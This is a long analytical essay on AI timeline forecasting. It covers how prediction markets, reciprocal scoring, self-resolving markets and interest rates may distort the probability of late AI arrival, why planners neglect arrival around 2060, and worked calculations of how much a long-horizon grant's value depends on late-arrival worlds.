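Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives late, and otherwise expects it in about 2033. At 5% interest, a "no" share, which pays if AI arrives late, is worth about 6 cents to the trader today, and a "yes" share is worth about 57 cents. The trader will buy "no" only if it costs less than 6 cents, and "yes" only if it costs less than 57 cents, which means "no" costs more than 43 cents. The market could show any chance of late arrival from 6% to 43% without giving this trader a reason to correct it. If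 money also loses three quarters of its value when AI arrives, the upper limit rises to 86%.

Traders can avoid some of the wait by selling their shares early, but then they are betting on what other traders will think when they sell. Sarma and colleagues add that markets with few traders are easy to manipulate, and that people with a stake in AI companies might want to move the price. They also note that markets need criteria someone can check, which are usually easier to meet than a broad idea of AGI. As a result, market forecasts have earlier dates and a thinner tail.

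The last date on a scale can thin the tail further. The invented forecast in the first section gave 12% to arrival from 2051 to 2100 and 8% to arrival after 2100 or never. If a platform's scale stops at 2100 with no later option, the forecaster has to spread the 8% over earlier dates. Spreading it in proportion leaves 13% after 2050 instead of 20%. An "after 2100" option fixes this, but forecasters then earn the same score however they divide the 8% between 2110 and never. The score therefore gives them no reason to think about the difference.

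### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers reward forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve. They divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median answer. If forecasters expect the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to match them is to do the same. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used this method for long-run questions about existential risk.

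*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten outcomes about four weeks ahead, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, a second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third could win them only by lottery.

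The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, with standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), compared with −0.34 for the lottery group. Participants also gave their 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles. When Karger and colleagues scored all five percentiles together, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). But they measured the error as each percentile's squared distance from the result, which a forecaster can minimise by giving the same number five times. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether reciprocal scoring leads forecasters to report their tails honestly.

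Another limit, Lehmann points out, is that the method calls for two groups predicting each other, but the participants were predicting superforecasters, who were themselves competing to be right about real outcomes. The participants may have treated matching the panel as the same thing as finding the truth. For 2060, there is no panel whose members expect their forecasts to be checked against real outcomes soon.

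Groups can also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could agree on 500 million after careful modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero without doing any work. If everyone knows that one of them always does the careful modelling, the others have to do it too. With AI timelines the quick search is especially tempting, because anyone can look up the Metaculus median.

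Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from reporting unusual views. In the previous section's example, Clara gave late arrival a 60% chance. If Clara expects the other group's median to be 20%, the answer that scores best is 20%, and the results won't reflect the evidence behind the 60%. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information, since someone on the other side will probably find the same evidence. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But Clara may disagree because of a different view of how the world works, and the other team could know all of Clara's evidence and still say 20%.

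### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays traders without using the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. Most traders then earn money according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one, while the last few receive a flat fee.

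For example, suppose a trader raises the chance of late arrival from 20% to 30%. Under the proposal's logarithmic formula, the trader gains 0.055 points if the market closes at 35% and loses 0.053 if it closes at 15%. The proposal uses the final forecast in place of the actual outcome because the last trader has seen the most information.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have private evidence that is independent given the true outcome. AI forecasters share too much of their evidence to fit the independence assumption well. If most traders share a mistaken assumption, a trader who corrects it may lose money. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that tail probabilities may be hard to elicit when extreme outcomes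 are fairly likely.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods, called the evidence that they work "sparse and weak", and could not yet recommend using them. Many are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay. In one experiment on forecasting improbable events, however, rewarding people for matching a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy as much as rewarding them by Brier score did.

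### Chains of short-run questions

Organisers could instead break a long forecast into short ones. The chance of reaching 2060 without transformative AI is the chance of reaching 2028 without it, times the chance of then reaching 2030 without it, and so on. A dollar paid in two years is worth 91 cents today, so each short forecast offers a real incentive.

But the early links contain very little information about the tail. Two forecasters who each give a 12% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 will receive identical scores in 2028, even if one gives late arrival 5% and the other 40%. Other short-run questions, such as whether AI can run a company by 2030, help only if the answers would change people's minds about later dates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive", and the best crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was expected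 to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

In another kind of chain, today's forecasters predict the probability that a panel will give in 2031, the 2031 panel predicts the probability that a 2036 panel will give, and so on until AI arrives or the deadline passes. Later panels will know more, so this rewards forecasters for anticipating new evidence, but it also rewards them for guessing which opinions will be fashionable. A shared mistake could pass from panel to panel for decades.

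### LEAP's panel as judge

LEAP lets its own panel decide whether AGI has arrived. This helps with the problem of defining AGI in advance, but a forecaster who says 2060 still has to wait until then to be scored. A panel must also still exist to make the decision. *Introducing LEAP* described a three-year project, and the AGI question runs until 2100.

The rule probably makes the tail slightly too thick. If a majority of panelists took three years to recognise AGI, the chance that AGI exists by 2050 would equal the chance that they agree by 2053. That chance is about 44% on the experts' figures, so the chance of AGI arriving after 2050 would be 56% instead of 60%.

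The disputed 23% figure for "rapid" progress came from a 2025 LEAP question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the world at the end of 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) compared reading an expected share of panelists as a probability to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win. One forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 80% of panelists to say it happened if it did and 10% if it didn't, which makes the expected share 24%. Another who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 24% of panelists to say it was, would give the same answer.

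Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, which might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" covered even slower progress, and that asking about the panel's future opinion made it possible to reward accuracy. The author agreed that the results needed clearer wording, and by early December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

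This mistake doesn't affect LEAP's AGI figures, because that question asks for a probability. But Bouchard also mentions an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as lightning strikes. If the format can change an answer by a factor of 750,000, a 2% chance of "never" on a forecasting platform may mean very little.

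### How accurate are forecasts after 25 years?

There is very little direct evidence. Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasting exercises and found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were and that organisers seldom compared the forecasts with a simple rule. The people who ran or funded even the most prominent exercises seemed never to have checked how accurate the forecasts were.

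The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, the researchers could score all the forecasts.

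| | Average Brier score, specialists | Average Brier score, others | How often change happened within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

Nuclear specialists kept an advantage over 25 years, beating a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Border specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors in border forecasts grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors in nuclear weapons forecasts. So forecasting 25 years ahead isn't always hopeless, but expertise doesn't guarantee skill at it.

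The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, most of whom made quick guesses. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly and have a long history, neither of which is true of AI. Forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and too few border changes, so the study doesn't support moving AI dates earlier or later.

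Superforecasters' records don't show how well they can forecast decades ahead. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that those records come from questions that resolved quickly and whose answers seemed between 10% and 90% likely. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether the same methods help with rare, extreme events. The 2022 tournament later showed almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run views.

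People tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly chance adds up, which makes their probabilities for distant arrival dates too high. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 4% chance of arriving each year should give it a 38% chance of arriving after 2050 and only a 5% chance of arriving after 2100. If they answer 38% for 2050 and then 25% for 2100, because the second question feels much like the first, their second answer is five times too high. The 25% is reasonable only if they think AI might be impossible or that the yearly chance will fall.

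### Do interest rates reveal a date?

Financial markets might provide a forecast that people back with money. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be either much richer or dead by 2045 have less reason to save for it, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Long-term rates after inflation were then below 2%, so either investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, or markets were badly wrong.

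A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero and θ is 1, the rate is 2.5% with growth of 1.5% a year, and 16% if AI raises growth to 15%.

Suppose investors think AI will either raise growth to 15% after seven years or have no effect for 30 years. The second possibility is a kind of right tail.

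| Chance of no effect within 30 years | 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 2.5% |

The interest rate falls quickly as the tail grows, because a payment in 30 years is most valuable in the worlds where AI hasn't made everyone rich. If investors gave explosive growth a 40% chance, the rate would be only 1.6 percentage points higher than if they gave it none. Government borrowing or a change in people's saving habits could hide a difference of that size. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but we can't use them to tell a 60% tail from a 100% one.

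Expecting AI could also make people save more, which would push interest rates down. Workers who fear losing their jobs may build up savings, and others may want to own as much capital as possible before AI makes labour less valuable. A few well-informed investors can't easily correct the market, because they would have to bet on rising rates for years and would never collect if AI ended in catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that markets might be wrong, and suggest that anyone who thinks so could borrow at low rates.

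### Which way the flaws push the tail

| Flaw | Effect on the stated chance of late arrival | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Money loses value after AI arrives | Usually raises it | Cash prizes and real-money markets |
| Traders lose interest while they wait | Lets errors in both directions last | Real-money markets |
| No option after the last date | Lowers it | Manifold's AGI question |
| Narrow criteria | Lowers it for transformative AI | Metaculus and Manifold |
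| A panel has to agree | Raises it slightly | LEAP |
| Rewards for matching others | Moves it towards the common view | Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets |
| Underestimating how yearly chances add up | Raises it, especially after 2100 | Any survey or platform |

The loss of money's value could distort a forecast far more than the other distortions, but it can't explain the thick tails in the AI Impacts surveys, where nobody's pay depends on when AI arrives. The panel rule accounts for perhaps four points of LEAP's 60%. Most of the rest is the opinion of people who have little to gain from being right about 2060 and have never learned how accurate they are at such forecasts. Planners therefore have reason to treat the figure as uncertain, but not to treat it as zero.

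## Why is late arrival often ignored in practice?

Most of society plans as if transformative AI will never arrive, while some people who work on AI risk seem to plan as if it will arrive within a few years. Neither approach prepares for transformative AI arriving in 2060. The evidence that people in the field neglect late arrival is limited, but it is easy to find several habits that would lead them to do so. Ignoring late arrival is a serious mistake when a plan takes thirty years to produce results, though it is nearly harmless when the results come within three.

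### Who ignores it?

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early AI. The public may not push them to do more. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that people thought transformative developments unlikely, which could lead governments to invest too little in long-term safety. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told Ord in a July 2026 interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, that even officials who expect AI early may not act on that expectation.

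A pension fund that never discusses AI is in effect assuming that AI will arrive late or never. But it isn't preparing for late arrival, because the world could change a great deal before then. Ord points out that by 2035 today's leading AI companies may have gone under, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and AI may have pushed unemployment above 10%.

Ord thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be making a different mistake. They have good reason to hedge by giving early AI more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But Ord suspects that some have gone further and are betting on early AI, at the expense of work that takes longer. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but he isn't sure how large the problem is because it is hard to know what everyone in the field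 is doing.

In the interview, Ord complained about people who tell everybody to do only work that could make a demonstrable difference within 12 months. Wiblin had not heard anyone give advice that extreme. Ord accepted that people may not be following such advice, and that those who give it may only want to shift the balance a little.

Other signs are mixed. On several forums, the most popular comment on Ord's essay came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that most people should focus on short timelines. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is working on a new approach to safe AI that could take many years. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, delayed their summer forecast partly to finish *AI 2040: Plan A*, so even they seem to be looking further ahead. A count of grants by the year in which they should produce results would be much better evidence.

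The meaning of "long timelines" has also changed. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that, before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, whereas many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Ord's examples of planning for long timelines are mostly about the 2030s. Someone can therefore prepare carefully for long timelines without considering the possibility that AGI arrives as late as 2060.

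### One year in place of a distribution

People probably ignore late arrival partly because of how forecasts are reported. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. This is an impression rather than an experimental result, but newspapers have made similar mistakes.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists several news reports that misdescribed the forecasts. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the forecasters had once been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. The *Washington Post* compared the forecasters' old mode, or most likely year, with Daniel Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from 2027 adds a year and makes it look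 as if a firm prediction had failed. The forecasters admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

Planners can make the same mistake with their own forecasts. The median of the invented forecast from the first section is the end of 2033. A planner who treats that date as a deadline will give full value to a project that finishes in 2032 and none to an equally good one that finishes in 2034. But the chance that AI has not arrived is 56% at the end of 2032 and 47% at the end of 2034, so the second project is worth only a little less than the first.

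Quoting an interval helps, but it can also hide the tail. In July 2026, Ord summarised Kokotajlo's latest forecast as a 10% chance of AI within nine months, a 50% chance within about four years and a 90% chance within 14 years. A listener could easily mistake 2040 for the latest possible date. A forecaster can prevent this by also giving the chance of arrival after 2050.

Ord's preferred short summary is "we don't know", but he worries that a government minister might take this as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within one year or in ten, the town below needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

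### Vivid scenarios and vague tails

*AI 2027* follows one path in detail. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors knew of no good scenarios that played events all the way through. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began drafting in January 2024. His median had moved to 2028 when they published it in April 2025.

A story has to happen on particular dates, so it can't show how much probability lies on other dates. An AI company losing control of its systems in 2027 is also easier to picture than AI arriving in 2060, which could happen in many different ways.

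Wiblin said the AI Futures forecasters have spent much more time modelling rapid progress than slow progress, so their probability for late dates may be little more than an allowance for being wrong. He also couldn't tell whether they had in mind a technical obstacle or a war that destroys civilisation as the cause of delay. Ord thinks people have given longer timelines so little thought that somebody should start a list of projects people would regret not beginning now if they learned they had another 10 or 15 years.

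### The company forecasters keep

People who expect AI late seldom go into AI safety, so those in the field can easily overestimate how much agreement there is about timelines. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI before 2040 and 700 expect it later. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second go into AI safety, 30 of the 37 recruits (81%) will expect AGI before 2040, compared with 30% of all the researchers.

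Colleagues influence one another's timelines. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Lifland's forecasts, in which his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. Lifland thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Those people may also have had good arguments.

Forecasters can overcorrect for this effect. In 2021 Lifland's median was about 2060, and he generally assumed that the field attracted people with short timelines. Rapid progress since then has made that median look much too late. For a forecaster who suspects that colleagues are a biased sample, looking for arguments from outside the field is safer than adding a fixed number of years to their dates.

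### When AI could arrive and when it will

When a forecast assumes no slowdown, readers often forget the condition and take the date as a prediction of what will happen. Ord gives at least a 10% chance that deliberate choices, such as a treaty, will keep AGI from arriving by 2040.

Ord also objects that forecasts with this condition are hard to prove wrong. If governments ban advanced AI in 2032, a person who predicted it for 2035 can say it would have arrived on time.

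Wiblin defended forecasts of what is technically possible because they set a deadline for deciding whether to go ahead and how to do so safely. This defense makes sense for a treaty negotiator, who needs to know when a country could break the treaty. The forecasts are less useful to a researcher choosing between improving today's safety methods and looking for fundamentally better ones. If a treaty delays AI until 2045, there may be time for the better methods even though a company could have built it in 2032.

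### Following the latest model

Discussion of timelines tends to follow new models. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), Wiblin describes how forecasts moved earlier at the start of 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, they moved later than they had been before those models appeared. By the time he published this, Claude Opus 4.5 had reversed opinion again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then two months later compared the new ones to a powerful alien tool.

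Opinion swung three times in about a year, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 benchmarks, shows only one change of pace over a much longer period. AI improved at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times as fast from September 2024 until at least mid-2026. Wiblin brought his own AGI forecast forward by only about a year in response to everything he learned in the first half of 2026.

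Someone considering a ten-year project in 2025 would have heard reasons to drop it, then to start it, then to drop it again. New models also provide evidence mainly about the next few years. There is no comparable source of regular evidence about 2060, so people can stop discussing late dates even if nobody has found a reason to think them less likely. Some news does warrant a large response, and forecasters were right to take METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress seriously because it was based on much more than a change of mood.

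### Fear of wasted work

Ord thinks people also avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived first. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first idea to a real effect on readers. If AI transformed the world after three and a half years, while the publisher was typesetting the manuscript, the author would bitterly regret having started. Someone who never starts the book may lose just as much, but has no abandoned manuscript to regret.

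Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. It came out in time, and he has since met many people who say it inspired them to work on those risks. He then decided there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

In a field that values urgency, choosing a five-year degree over a six-month project can look complacent, which may add to the problem. But sounding urgent in public can backfire. Ord expects people to dismiss warnings about AI if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, because so many of them took that year as a prediction.

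### Ord's case for planning with broad timelines

Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of credible arrival dates because that range is so wide. In March 2026 he gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to write keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were not a concern.

More generally, let S be the chance that AI leaves enough time for a slow project, and let k be how many times as much good it would then do as a quick project. If the slow project is worthless when AI arrives first, and the quick one always finishes in time, the slow one is better when

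k × S > 1

With S at 80%, the slow project has to do only 1.25 times as much good as the quick one. Ord thinks much larger multiples are fairly common because organisations and fields of research can grow. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Ord had to ask Allan Dafoe, one of the founders of AI governance, what the term meant. Governments now compete for the field's experts.

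Ord accepts that early work on AI safety has other advantages, including how few people are doing it now. Allowing for these, he guesses that someone's best option would remain the best about half the time if it took five to ten years to pay off.

In his view, some people can do urgent work while others start institutions or work their way up in government, so no one has to prepare for every date. Late arrival also favours different projects. Building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be extremely important if it is ten years away. Someone planning for the 2030s also has less reason to follow AI news every day or to compromise their values to please whoever is in power.

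### Objections to Ord's case

Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but still thought that most people should concentrate on early AI. One reason was leverage, although Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether extra work makes more difference when AI comes early. Greenblatt also expected AI sooner than Ord did, with about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. If that milestone makes slow projects worthless, a five-year project has to do at least twice as much good as a quick one to be worth choosing.

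Greenblatt added that work aimed at early AI should still be useful if AI comes late. For example, a method for detecting deception in today's models might help in 2040, but a training programme that produces its first experts in 2036 can't help in 2029.

Ord accepted nearly all of this but replied that it doesn't apply to everyone. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 may have no short-term option that is nearly as good. Ord said Greenblatt was right to keep doing what he was doing.

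Ord's examples of successful slow projects are less convincing, because he chose them after they had succeeded. If one new organisation in ten does 20 times as much good as a quick project and the other nine achieve nothing, starting an organisation does twice as much good on average as a quick project. That is clearly worthwhile if there is an 80% chance of having enough time, but it only breaks even at 50%.

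Ord's 20% estimate also predates the news of autumn 2026. If the chance of having five more years were only 15%, a slow project would have to do nearly seven times as much good as a quick one. Some projects might still do that much good, but many fewer than Ord had in mind in March.

### When is it reasonable to ignore 2060?

A planner can safely simplify a forecast if the simplification doesn't change the decision. The invented forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival after 2050 or never. Suppose a planner drops that 20% and scales the rest up to 100%. The table shows how this changes the chance that a project finishes before AI arrives.

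| Project finishes at the end of | Chance using the whole forecast | Chance ignoring late arrival | Share of the project's value missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 78% | 73% | 7% |
| 2036 | 42% | 28% | 34% |
| 2045 | 26% | 7.5% | 71% |
| 2055 | 19% | 0% | 100% |

For a three-year project, the error from ignoring late arrival is smaller than most people's uncertainty about the forecast. The error doesn't affect a choice between two projects that both finish in 2029, because both lose the same share of their value. An AI safety researcher deciding what to work on next year can therefore ignore the possibility that AI arrives as late as 2060.

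The same habit causes trouble in decisions about long-term work. If that researcher joined a committee deciding whether to fund the brain disease programme, ignoring late arrival would make the programme look worthless.

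## How much of a long-horizon cause's value comes from worlds where AI arrives late?

Scenarios where AI arrives late can account for most of a long-horizon cause's expected value, even if they are unlikely. In the main example below, a programme produces equal benefits each year from 2031 to 2070, but the benefits stop when transformative AI arrives. Arrival after 2050 has a 20% probability but accounts for 70% of the programme's expected value. That share falls to 30% if half of each year's benefit continues after AI arrives. If the benefits do stop completely, the programme is worth only a quarter of what it would be worth without AI.

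### From one payoff to many

The simplest case is a project with a single payoff. If it delivers a benefit b in year T, and the benefit counts only if AI hasn't arrived by then, its expected value is b × S(T). In the Forethought essay, for example, Ord's five-year book keeps 80% of its value.

Some of that 80% comes from worlds where AI arrives in 2035, and some from worlds where it arrives in 2070. Ord's forecast gives late arrival a probability of roughly 30%, so those worlds supply 30/80, or about 38%, of the book's expected value. The share from late-arrival worlds is S(2050) / S(T) for any single payoff at time T before 2050, and 100% for a payoff after 2050.

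Most causes pay out over many years, so the calculation adds up the years:

expected value = Σ b(t) × S(t)

Some benefits continue after AI arrives. If a fraction r of each year's benefit survives, the formula becomes

expected value = Σ b(t) × [S(t) + r × (1 − S(t))]

In year t, there is a probability S(t) that the full benefit counts and a probability 1 − S(t) that only a fraction r of it does. That fraction should include only what the project adds, so r is zero if AI would have cured the same patients anyway.

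### A benefit spread over forty years

Suppose a grant's naive value, which makes no allowance for AI, is 1,000 years of healthy life, with 25 in each year from 2031 to 2070. The survival probabilities below follow the invented forecast from the first section, except that more of the probability of arrival between 2051 and 2100 falls early in that period. S(2050) is 0.20, and r is zero.

| Decade | Naive value | Average S(t) | Expected value | Part from worlds where AI arrives after 2050 |
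|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031–2040 | 250 | 0.45 | 112.5 | 50 |
| 2041–2050 | 250 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 2051–2060 | 250 | 0.17 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 2061–2070 | 250 | 0.13 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 | 175 |

If AI arrives after 2050, the grant produces its full benefit in each of the first two decades, which contributes 50 (250 × 0.20) per decade. Any benefit after 2050 must come from worlds where AI arrives late. In total, these worlds contribute 175 out of 250, or 70%.

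Worlds where AI arrives late can account for 70% of the grant's value despite having a 20% probability, because the grant does much more good in them. It delivers an average of 875 years of healthy life if AI arrives late, compared with 94 if AI arrives by 2050.

More than half of the 175 comes from benefits that people receive before 2051. The benefit to a child whom the programme helps in 2035 still counts towards the late-arrival share if AI arrives in 2060. So a grant's value can depend heavily on late arrival even if most of the good it does is not in the distant future.

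A planner who drops late arrival and scales up the other probabilities to total 100% would value the grant at 94 instead of 250, a loss of 62%. The loss is slightly less than late arrival's 70% share of the value because the planner shifts its probability to the remaining worlds.

### Testing the 70%

Each row below changes one part of the example.

| Assumption | Naive value kept | Share from late-arrival worlds |
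|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 70% |
| Half of each benefit survives AI (r = 0.5) | 62.5% | 30% |
| Thinner tail, S(2050) = 0.10 | 18% | 48% |
| Same tail, but other arrivals come sooner | 19% | 92% |
| AI takes ten years to reach the people the grant helps | 45% | 43% |
| LEAP experts' forecast of AGI | 62% | 86% |

When half of each benefit survives, the grant's value rises from 94 to 547 in worlds where AI arrives early, but only from 875 to 938 in worlds where it arrives late. The grant is still worth more when AI arrives late, but it no longer depends on late arrival.

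For the thinner tail, the average survival probabilities in the four decades are 0.40, 0.18, 0.085 and 0.065. Halving S(2050) cuts the late share by about a third, from 70% to 48%. The late worlds are half as likely, but a benefit is still much more likely to be realized in full in one of them.

The fourth row lowers the values for the first two decades to 0.25 and 0.21 and leaves everything after 2050 unchanged. It fits the view of a forecaster who expects AI within a few years unless something, such as a lasting ban, delays it for decades. The grant loses value, but nearly all of what remains comes from worlds where AI arrives late.

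The ten-year delay is included because AI may transform rich countries well before it reaches a rural clinic. With the delay, a benefit in 2045 counts in full as long as AI had not arrived by 2035. The delay nearly doubles the grant's value without changing the AI forecast.

The last row is approximate. It interpolates linearly between the LEAP panel's published points, and AGI could arrive before AI transforms the world. But someone who accepts those figures should see the grant as fairly valuable and very dependent on late arrival.

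Ordinary discounting makes a smaller difference. If the funder also discounts benefits by 4% a year, the grant keeps 30% of its discounted naive value, and the late share is 61%. Late decades matter less because the discount had already reduced their value. A funder whose discount rate already includes an allowance for AI should remove that part first to avoid double-counting the risk.

### A large share of a small value

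The 70% figure is the share of the grant's value that depends on late arrival. It isn't a reason to fund the grant, because the funder needs to know how much value there is in total. Benefits that begin after 2050 get all their expected value from late-arrival worlds, yet in the example they keep only 15% of their naive value.

Suppose another grant costs the same and produces 400 years of healthy life, split evenly between 2027 and 2028. On the same forecast, it keeps 91% of its value, or 364 years, and only 22% of that comes from worlds where AI arrives late. Its 364 years exceed the slow grant's 250, despite its much lower naive value and much smaller late share.

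A different use of the late share is to find out how much a decision relies on the tail. If the slow grant had a naive value of 2,000, it would be worth 500 and would beat the quick one. A planner who ignored late arrival would compare 188 with 355 and choose the quick one. It would then be worth checking whether the 20% is right before funding the slow grant. If the slow grant's naive value were only 500, it would lose with or without the tail, so the check would be a waste of time.

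The grant's value and its late share can also move in opposite directions. In the fourth row of the table, where non-late arrivals come sooner, the value falls from 250 to 190 while the late share rises from 70% to 92%. News that AI is close can therefore make a slow cause less worth funding and more dependent on late arrival.

### Estimates based on a discount rate

Published estimates of how much AI timelines reduce a charity's value mostly use a discount rate, which lowers a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. They give the total reduction, but not the share of the value that depends on AI arriving late.

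The best-known examples concern GiveWell, an organisation that recommends global health charities. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that GiveWell's 4% discount rate didn't account enough for transformative AI. GiveWell had attributed 1.4 percentage points of that rate to major changes that could upset its estimates. Ajeya Cotra's forecast at the time, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, alone implied a 3.8% chance each year. The AI Impacts median of 2059 implied 1.9%.

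The post then applied two higher discount rates to deworming charities, which treat children for parasitic worms. Much of the estimated benefit comes years later, as higher income when the children grow up. A 7% rate, roughly matching Cotra's forecast, cut the charities' cost-effectiveness by 45 to 46%, while a 5% rate, roughly matching the AI Impacts survey, cut it by 19%.

Sanjay Joshi, reviewing GiveWell's discount rate for the charity analysts SoGive, recommended raising it to 4.8%, which would lower deworming's cost-effectiveness by about 15%. Most of the increase came from raising the allowance for catastrophic risks to 2.3% a year, an estimate Joshi described as "non-resilient", meaning new information could easily change it.

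These reductions are much smaller than the 75% loss in the example above. One reason is that Cotra's 2040 and the survey's 2059 are much later than the invented forecast's median of 2033. Another is that when a charity's income gains begin in eight years, some of its benefits arrive before AI is likely to.

A fixed rate also gives the wrong shape. With a median arrival seven years away, a constant annual chance of AI arriving would be 9.4%. Only 9% of the probability would then fall after 2050, and the slow grant would keep 16% of its value instead of 25%. The post notes this problem and suggests tracking the probability that no major change has happened by each year, which is S(t).

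The tail is thicker when forecasters don't know the yearly chance that AI arrives. Suppose it is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The chance that AI still hasn't arrived after 24 years is less than 1% in the first case and 62% in the second, which averages to 31%. With a known yearly chance of 11%, halfway between the two, it would be only 6%. If AI still hasn't arrived after 24 years, the yearly chance was probably low all along.

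*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Peter Sozou that makes this precise. Sozou was explaining why people and animals discount delayed rewards. If a stored reward has a constant chance of being lost each year, its expected value falls exponentially. But if the chance itself is uncertain, and the possible values follow a particular distribution, the average is

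S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where t is the number of years from now and k sets how quickly the curve falls. With k at 1/7, the median is again seven years away, but 23% of the probability now falls after 2050. The slow grant keeps 26% of its value, very close to the original example. Joshi also allowed for uncertainty about the discount rate, but lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. For AI timelines, that adjustment is probably far too small.

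### When AI makes a benefit larger

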